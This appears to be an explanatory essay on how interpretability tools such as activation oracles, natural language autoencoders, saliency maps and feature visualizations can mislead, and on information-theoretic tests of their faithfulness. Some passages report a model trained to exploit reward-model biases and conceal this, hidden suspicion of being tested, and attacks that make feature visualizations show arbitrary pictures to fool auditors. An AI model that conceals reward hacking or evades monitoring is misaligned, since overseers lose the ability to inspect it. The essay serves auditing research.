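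A verbalizer's correct answer can still be misleading if it often gives the same answer for models where it is wrong. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for verbalizing the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The descriptions rarely mentioned the wrong secret word, except for generic words such as "book" and "song". With one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had a different secret. Even if "book" appeared in every description of a model whose secret was "book", it would be only 2.5 times as likely to appear there as in descriptions of the other models.

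Another useful check is to run an oracle without activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers asked an oracle about facts that its target, a Qwen model, was censoring. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it had already learned these facts, and it answered more readily without activations than with them. Fine-tuning seems to have partly removed the censorship, so we can't tell from these answers whether the oracle was reading the activations.

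### Wrong and vague answers

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make oracles more specific and less likely to invent details. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Most of the improvement is in ease of use. They call the gains in capability marginal, and the oracles still often invent details.

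An oracle can read information from activations but lose it when turning its probabilities into a one-word answer. On a yes-or-no test for sycophancy, an older oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But the relative probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" ranked the cases with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

On another task, the oracle had to explain why the language model Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation vector and 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B did worse when given the full text and asked the same question. An ideal reader with the text and the weights could do at least as well as one with the activations, so the oracle's advantage is a gain in usable information.

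Bauer and colleagues also asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Repeating the question can't add information beyond what the activations and the oracle's parameters contain, but it helps separate stable answers from random ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) likewise found that agreement among twenty answers was the best guide to how far to trust a free-text answer. When an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, it is better to have the oracle score each one.

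Agreement doesn't help if the question suggests the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had given a certain answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They argue that descriptions written without a question avoid this problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) similarly turns the activation into text that doesn't depend on the question.

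### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learns without them, by rebuilding each activation from its description. Its verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation vector a in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description z, and the reconstructor turns the description into a vector R(z). Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, after rescaling every activation vector to length 1:

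L = E[ ‖a − R(z)‖² ]

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / E[ ‖a − ā‖² ]

where ā is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that always produced ā would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer outputs separate words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

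Fresh copies of the target write nonsense when they receive an activation this way. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, a step called a "warm start". Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote these summaries when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The warm start alone explains 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. A penalty for departing from the initial writing style keeps the descriptions readable.

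Each description is under 500 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a description carries at most about 8,500 bits. If English carries about 1 bit per character and a token averages four characters, 2,000 bits is more realistic. A vector as large as the layer in the heatmap example takes up 65,536 bits, so a description usually has to leave something out. Many of the training passages are longer than 500 tokens, so a description can't copy them in full, although descriptions sometimes quote the input.

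The fraction of variance explained doesn't show what information a description leaves out. Suppose a vector has two independent coordinates. The first accounts for 75% of the variance, and the second accounts for the other 25% and is the only one that depends on T. A description that captures the first coordinate exactly and omits the second scores 0.75 but contains 0 bits about T.

### What the verbalizer inherits

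Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able than a model with the full text to draw its own conclusions, because it receives only one activation vector. This limit is practical at best, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a single vector almost always determines the whole prompt. In principle, a verbalizer could reconstruct the text and reason about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't encode. They also note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness, so those tests have the weakness that Li and colleagues identified.

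The verbalizer also starts with all the information stored in the target, which makes the researchers' main audit harder to interpret. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents, including a fake paper attributed to an Oxford research group. The paper describes biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name.

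The autoencoder's own training text didn't include the fabricated documents, but its two models began as copies of a model that had learned from them. The name of the study could have come from the verbalizer's inherited memory rather than from the activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the target learned, because the verbalizer inherited the knowledge from the target, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the target was using that knowledge while it wrote a particular answer. Starting the verbalizer from a copy made before the target learned from the documents would help separate the two explanations.

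### Perfect reconstruction from false sentences

The training objective doesn't require a description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* concludes that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation.

The exclusive-or network is an example of this. Its hidden layer has three possible states, which three sentences can distinguish: "neither input is on", "exactly one input is on" and "both inputs are on". The sentences can be paired with the states in six ways. If the reconstructor learns the same pairing as the verbalizer, all six give perfect reconstruction and 1½ bits of information about the inputs. However, all three sentences are true in only one pairing, and all three are false in two.

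Something similar can happen in a real model. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, cite an experiment in which different warm starts led to similar reconstruction accuracy but very different descriptions. The researchers trained one autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. They then had Claude judge whether each claim in the descriptions fit the input text:

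| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

With the false start, 99.3% of the final claims were implausible, but the reconstruction was almost as good as with the ordinary start. Even with the ordinary start, claims became less plausible as reconstruction improved.

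One reason may be that the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another autoencoder, trained only on the part of each summary about the end of the text, reached 0.67. False claims can also carry information if they vary systematically with the input. If the verbalizer always describes texts about dogs as being about cats, the reconstructor can learn to produce dog activations from descriptions of cats.

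Training removes words that carry no information. In a separate run, every summary included an added sentence about destroying Carthage, which disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that appears in every description has an entropy of 0 bits, so it takes up space without adding information.

These experiments used one fairly small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced more plausible descriptions, although it explained only about 0.61 of the variance. About 64% of claims about general themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details.

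### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measured how useful descriptions are separately from how well the input text supports them. For usefulness, a language model received only the description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. Another judge split the description into individual claims and checked each against the text. These are the results for four autoencoders that Anthropic released:

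| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

If the ten continuations are equally likely beforehand, identifying the right one takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. By Fano's inequality, 98% accuracy requires at least 3.1 bits. The Qwen descriptions therefore contain nearly all the information needed for this task, even though more than nine in ten of their claims have no support in the text.

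In one example, the input gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it contained were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader of the description could predict the kind of text that follows but would get the name wrong.

A description can therefore preserve information even if what it states is false. The 3.1 bits measure how much a reader could work out from the description, including a reader who knows which kinds of claim to disregard. They don't measure the chance that a sentence is correct.

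A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true. If a model is planning to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit", a description of that plan could be accurate, but a judge who has only the text might count it as unsupported because the word hasn't appeared yet. Lek and colleagues say that they measure whether the text supports a description, not whether the description is true of the model's computation.

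Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

False claims should make reconstruction worse, so reconstruction quality gives some evidence of whether claims are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to repeated claims.

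*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one released autoencoder by using the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into vectors, then choosing the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. This method chose a description of the right activation over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. A human reading only the descriptions would have less information than this method, which could compare the reconstructor's vectors with the real activation.

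### Editing a description to steer the model

False claims might matter less if the two models had invented a private code that only looks like English, since nobody would then take the words literally. The evidence for such a code is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found that rewording had little effect. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that models can pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist or by using private codes.

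Editing the descriptions offers a stronger check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions at the end of the line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", which other researchers had found in an earlier Claude model by a different method. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped ending its line with "rabbit", and about half the attempts produced the new rhyme. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

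The edit included the word "mouse", so steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

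Steering can expose a scrambled code. Suppose a verbalizer for the exclusive-or network describes (0, 0) as "exactly one input is on" and (1, 0) as "both inputs are on". Someone who starts at (0, 0) and edits the first description into the second would expect the output to fall from 1 to 0. Instead, the reconstructor turns the edited description into (1, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1. Edits that work as expected are therefore evidence that the reconstructor maps words to activations according to roughly their ordinary meanings.

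They are weaker evidence that the original description was true. A vector that promotes "mouse" could work whether or not the model had been planning to write "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* similarly objects that the model in the reward experiment may respond to the steering vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the altered state influences the choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards.

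The same difficulty affects claims that a model privately suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in 50 descriptions from each conversation. They found them in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model toward awareness of testing. Something in the activations evidently tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state encoding artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way.

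### Rewarding and testing truth

Reconstruction also fails to reward some true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning that it is horizontal provides 1 bit of information, because it rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess has the same expected error as before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the statement.

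Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove it. For example, if the noisy vector could have come from either "up" or "right", the description "horizontal" identifies the original as "right". On Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 77.8% for their standard autoencoder, and the descriptions were about as useful. However, the new objective still rewards informative descriptions whether or not their claims are true.

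*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes instead training the target model to represent chosen content in a form that a simple probe can read. In a small test environment, this raised the share of the chosen content that a probe-based auditor could check from 37% to 100%. However, someone must decide in advance what should be readable, and the training changes the model that people wanted to inspect.

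Researchers can also test explanations of behavior without knowing what an activation means. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns these explanations into predictions about how editing the prompt will affect the model's behavior. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and the prediction was that renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change how often this happened. The researchers made the edit and measured the result. They count a prediction as true if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changes by at most 15. An investigator had thought even the false predictions were promising enough to test, so sounding plausible isn't enough to pass.

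## Using the inequality to test explanation methods

The data processing inequality is useful for testing explanation methods because an explanation that gives more information about T than its supposed source contains must get the rest from somewhere else. Suppose a tool guesses both inputs of the exclusive-or network, supposedly from the hidden layer alone. Half the time, the activations fit two equally likely input pairs, so no method that uses only the activations can be right more than 75% of the time. A tool that is right 90% of the time must have another source, perhaps the input itself.

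In a real network, nobody knows the best score that the activations allow. A probe's score is only a lower bound on that best score, so an explanation that beats a probe may just be making information easier to use. Cases where the supposed source contains nothing relevant are easier to test. Li and colleagues tested such a case by withholding the activations, and Heap and colleagues by using untrained networks.

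### What a violation proves

A violation proves that Z contains information from a source other than A. Conversely, Buscemi's reverse data-processing theorem guarantees that if no processing of A could imitate Z, some guessing task will reveal a violation.

To prove this, suppose that A allows guesses at least as good as Z does in every task related to T. Consider tasks with one possible answer for each possible picture, where someone who has Z gives the answer that matches the picture. For each task, some rule for answering from A does at least as well as this. A minimax theorem then guarantees that a single rule does at least as well in all these tasks.

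Let p(z|t) be the probability of picture z when the fact is t, and r(z|t) the probability that the rule gives answer z when the fact is t. Some tasks involve only one fact and one correct answer, so r(z|t) must be at least p(z|t) for every t and z. For each t, both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so they must be equal. The rule therefore turns A into pictures that depend on T exactly as Z does.

Comparing mutual information can fail to detect an outside source that comparing the accuracy of guesses would reveal. In a counterexample by Körner and Marton, A has at least as much mutual information as Z with any variable related to them through T, yet no processing of A could reproduce Z.

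Finding no violation is inconclusive. The researcher may have tried the wrong guessing task, or the tool may have access to information outside A but show only information that A also contains.

### Randomizing the weights

Attribution maps often look convincing because they trace the object in a photograph. An edge detector does that too, without any access to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore checked whether maps change when the model does. Suppose the viewer already has the input X, and T is something the model learned. A map computed from X and the weights W satisfies

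I(T;Z|X) ≤ I(W;Z|X)

If the map is the same whatever the weights are, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so the map contains no information about what the model learned.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero while computing the gradient, hardly changed even when every layer was random. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were now unrelated to the digits.

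Looking at the maps was a poor way to detect changes. Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, still outlined a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched those in the original map. A display that shows only the size of each score hides this difference.

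Later researchers found that a map can fail the test for reasons unrelated to the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the maps for both networks can be similar and correct. They designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random one. In one task, each image joined two photographs, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted only that photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how one randomizes the weights.

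Sometimes a map shouldn't change when a network's parameters are randomized. For example, for the input (1, 0), randomizing the last multiplier of the exclusive-or network changes neither the Grad-CAM map nor the output.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about real networks. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the later layers can't respond to it either. A faithful map should therefore leave the patch blank, and randomizing the later layers shouldn't change that. In ResNet-34, where some connections skip layers, scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with their original values when the researchers randomized a single layer.

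A map can also pass the test without being informative. Researchers often compare maps using a similarity score that depends on their covariance, which is zero on average if one map is random noise. A method that produces pure noise therefore does very well, even though its maps contain no information about the model. Drawing the map twice with the same weights would expose the problem, because those two maps would also differ.

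This helps explain a conflict between two tests. Noisy gradient maps did better than Guided Backpropagation under weight randomization. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the parts of an image that each map rated highest, Guided Backpropagation was clearly better at finding the parts that affected the classifier's output.

Weight randomization can rule out a method whose maps stay the same when the model's behavior on those inputs changes. Passing the test doesn't show that a method is accurate, and the test isn't a sound way to rank methods.

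### Blurring the map

Tests that cover or blur pixels produce images unlike those in the training data, so a classifier may fail because the images look strange and not because they lack important information. Hooker and colleagues introduced RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to address this problem. ROAR deletes a fixed share of the map's highest-rated pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy gives the map a better score, because the map supposedly found the pixels that mattered.

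Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used the data processing inequality to test the benchmark itself. Suppose someone blurs an attribution map Z to get Z′ without looking at the image, its label or the model. Let T now be any fact about the model or about the method that made the map. Then

I(T;Z′|X) ≤ I(T;Z|X)

If the blurred map gets a better score, the improvement can't be due to additional information about the model.

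Their proof that this can happen uses two features, X₁ and X₂, which are independent fair bits. The correct label is X₁. T is the feature that the map rates as more important, and it is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The map is (2, 1) if T = 1 and (1, 2) if T = 2, so it gives 1 bit about T. The benchmark deletes the higher-rated feature by setting it to zero:

| Map | Features left | Information left about the label |
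|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, X₂) | 0 bits |
| (1, 2) | (X₁, 0) | 1 bit |

With both cases mixed together, the best classifier is right 75% of the time.

Suppose we replace the map's two ratings with their sum and a slightly smaller number. The sum is always 3, so the new map is always (3, 3 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. The map now gives 0 bits about T, but it gets a better score than before because the benchmark always deletes X₁ and the best classifier is then right only 50% of the time.

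The processing succeeds because it happens to suit the data. If the label were X₂, the same processing would always leave it visible, and the classifier would be right every time. The benchmark can also penalize an accurate map. If a badly trained model relied on X₂ when the label was X₁, a map that correctly highlighted X₂ would get the worst possible score.

Song and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real images. They first compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species, neither of which uses any information about a model. These are the accuracies after retraining:

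| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangular block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Deleting scattered pixels leaves enough neighboring pixels to recognize a bird, but deleting a block can remove the bird completely. Blurring an attribution map makes the deleted pixels clump together. The researchers tried an ordinary blur and a filter that replaces each pixel's rating with the highest one nearby. They used nine kinds of map, three datasets and three deletion rates, which gave 81 comparisons. The blur improved the score in 76 of them, and the other filter improved it in 74.

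They repeated the experiment on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the information that leaks through the shape of the deleted region. The blur improved 78 of 81 scores, and the other filter improved 76. Some differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. Across the unprocessed maps, a measure of patchiness in the deleted regions accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and deletion rate.

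These results show that a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a map contains more information about the model. They don't show that the original maps were uninformative, or that blurring is a bad idea. A person may find a blurred map easier to use, but ROAR doesn't measure this gain in usable information because it involves no human readers. Even if blurring had left the scores unchanged, the benchmark might have had some other bias. Song and colleagues don't recommend abandoning the benchmark, but they suggest reporting the smoothness of the maps along with the scores.

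### Explanations that encode the answer

Some explanation tools show only a few parts of the input, such as the words that supposedly determined a prediction. The choice of which parts to show can itself carry information, so those parts aren't necessarily the important ones just because someone can predict the label from them.

Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, so neither bit alone gives any information about it. A tool could show the first bit when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0. A reader who has learned this rule can get every label right by noticing which bit is shown, without looking at its value. The tool has computed the label from both bits and conveyed it through its choice of which one to show.

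*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with explanation tools that pair a selector, which chooses parts of the input, with a predictor, which guesses the label from them. When the two train together, the selector can learn to signal the label through which parts it chooses. On images of handwritten digits, the selector of a tool called L2X chose one pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time.

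With ten equally common digits, Fano's inequality means that the predictor received at least 2.9 bits about the digit. The researchers tested whether the pixel's value could supply this information by training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections of pixels. Because those selections don't depend on the image, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the digit from which pixels were selected. Given L2X's pixels, it was right only 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. The information must have come from the pixel's position, which can carry up to 9.6 bits in an image of 784 pixels.

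All of this is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the selector took the whole image as input. It looks like a violation only if we treat the pixel's value as the only source of information.

Jethani and colleagues also proposed a tool called REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random selections. With REAL-X's selections, the evaluator was 86.7% accurate on the digit images. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four tools on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

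*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition: an explanation is encoding if the tool's choice of which inputs to show tells you more about the label than the values of those inputs alone. In the exclusive-or example, if the first bit is 0, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning that the tool chose to show this bit tells you the label is 1, which adds 1 bit of information.

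The code can be less obvious. In another of their examples, a, b and c are fair bits. The label matches a 90% of the time if c = 1, and it matches b 90% of the time if c = 0. A tool might show whichever of a and b is relevant but leave out c. If it shows a = 1, someone who considers only that value should give the label 1 a 70% chance. Someone who knows how the tool chooses can infer that c = 1 and raise this to 90%. Under the forecaster's penalty that defines entropy, the average penalties are:

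| What the tool shows | Forecast from values alone | Forecast from values and choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always c | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whichever of a and b is relevant | 0.64 bits | 0.47 bits |
| c and the relevant input | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

The two forecasts differ only when the explanation is encoding. EVAL-X measures the forecast from values alone. It gives the best score to the non-encoding explanation that shows two inputs, but if the tool can show only one input, it scores the encoding explanation above the explanation that shows c. ROAR does not detect encoding at all. After it deletes the relevant input, the remaining two carry no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score.

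Puli and colleagues therefore penalize the EVAL-X score by subtracting a multiple of the conditional mutual information between the label and the tool's selection, given the values shown. They prove that, with a large enough multiple, the new score ranks any given encoding explanation below any given non-encoding one. When they limited REAL-X to one of four image patches, they found with this score that it was encoding too. It selected the patch that determined the label but left out the color that made that patch relevant.

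They also tested explanations by Llama 3. Each review described a day and a movie with one adjective each, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They prompted Llama 3 to judge the movie and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the ending. Someone reading the list would wrongly conclude that the ending didn't matter.

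*Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the known cases in which jointly trained tools can leak information. It finds that when labels depend on a feature only through the range it falls in, such as whether it is negative, L2X can still leak information through its choices, however many possible labels there are.

A test for encoding can show that the displayed values don't account for all of an explanation's predictive power, but passing the test doesn't show that the model used those values. For example, if two inputs are always equal, a tool that always shows the second is non-encoding, even if the model ignores that input. Training the test's evaluator on the model's outputs instead of the true labels doesn't solve this, because the two inputs predict the outputs equally well. The test also depends on that evaluator, which may be inaccurate.

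### Feature visualizations that show arbitrary pictures

A visualization can depend on the weights and still be unrelated to how a network processes ordinary images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits that make a unit's feature visualization show anything they choose, including the Mona Lisa.

Their circuit exploits the fact that the images produced during feature visualization look very different from photographs. Let F be the original unit and D a unit with the picture they want to display. A small classifier, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images. For units whose activations are never negative, the circuit works like this:

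B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

In these formulas, A is the manipulated unit and k is a very large number. For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, C is zero and A equals D, so it produces D's picture. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Adding the circuit to Inception V1 reduced its accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

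If D's picture has nothing to do with F, it contains 0 bits about how the manipulated unit responds to photographs. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which gives only an upper limit. Weight randomization wouldn't expose the trick either. The Mona Lisa is stored in the weights, so randomizing them would make it disappear, and the visualization would pass the test.

In another attack, Geirhos and colleagues added components to ResNet-50 that switch on only when a unit's activation exceeds what photographs produce. All 512 units in a layer then had nearly identical visualizations, but the network's accuracy did not change.

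An auditor could discover such additions by inspecting the network's architecture. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids this by changing only the existing weights. The researchers fine-tune the network so that, in the region the synthesized images pass through, the gradient points toward a chosen picture. A second training objective keeps activations on real images close to their original values. The attack works on several kinds of network, including vision transformers, though in larger ones the result may only resemble the chosen picture. The researchers also propose a way to recover what the feature really responds to. They note that earlier researchers had used fine-tuning to manipulate top-activating examples, so checking a visualization against real photographs isn't a complete defense.

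Ordinary networks can also treat synthesized images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared Inception V1's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for the feature visualization of that class. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, these were no more similar than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes. They also found that 2–4% of the units in three ResNets never activated on any training image, and that visualizations of inactive channels looked just like those of active ones.

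They then asked what a perfect feature visualization could guarantee. Suppose someone has the images that activate a unit least and most, along with both activations. Predicting the midpoint of the two activations for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, or even that it will correctly tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

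The second guarantee fails even for a simple weighted sum, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The minimum is always 0, at (0, 0), and the maximum is always 1, at (1, 1). But the value at (1, 0) is w₁, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. If a function has only one input and is known to be a straight line, the two extremes do determine it.

These are worst-case limits, like the results of Günther and colleagues on attribution maps. Synthetic images helped participants in Borowski and colleagues' study predict activations, so real units must be more predictable than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues report what they call very preliminary evidence that people find units easier to interpret when the path from a photograph to the synthesized image starts out closer to a straight line.
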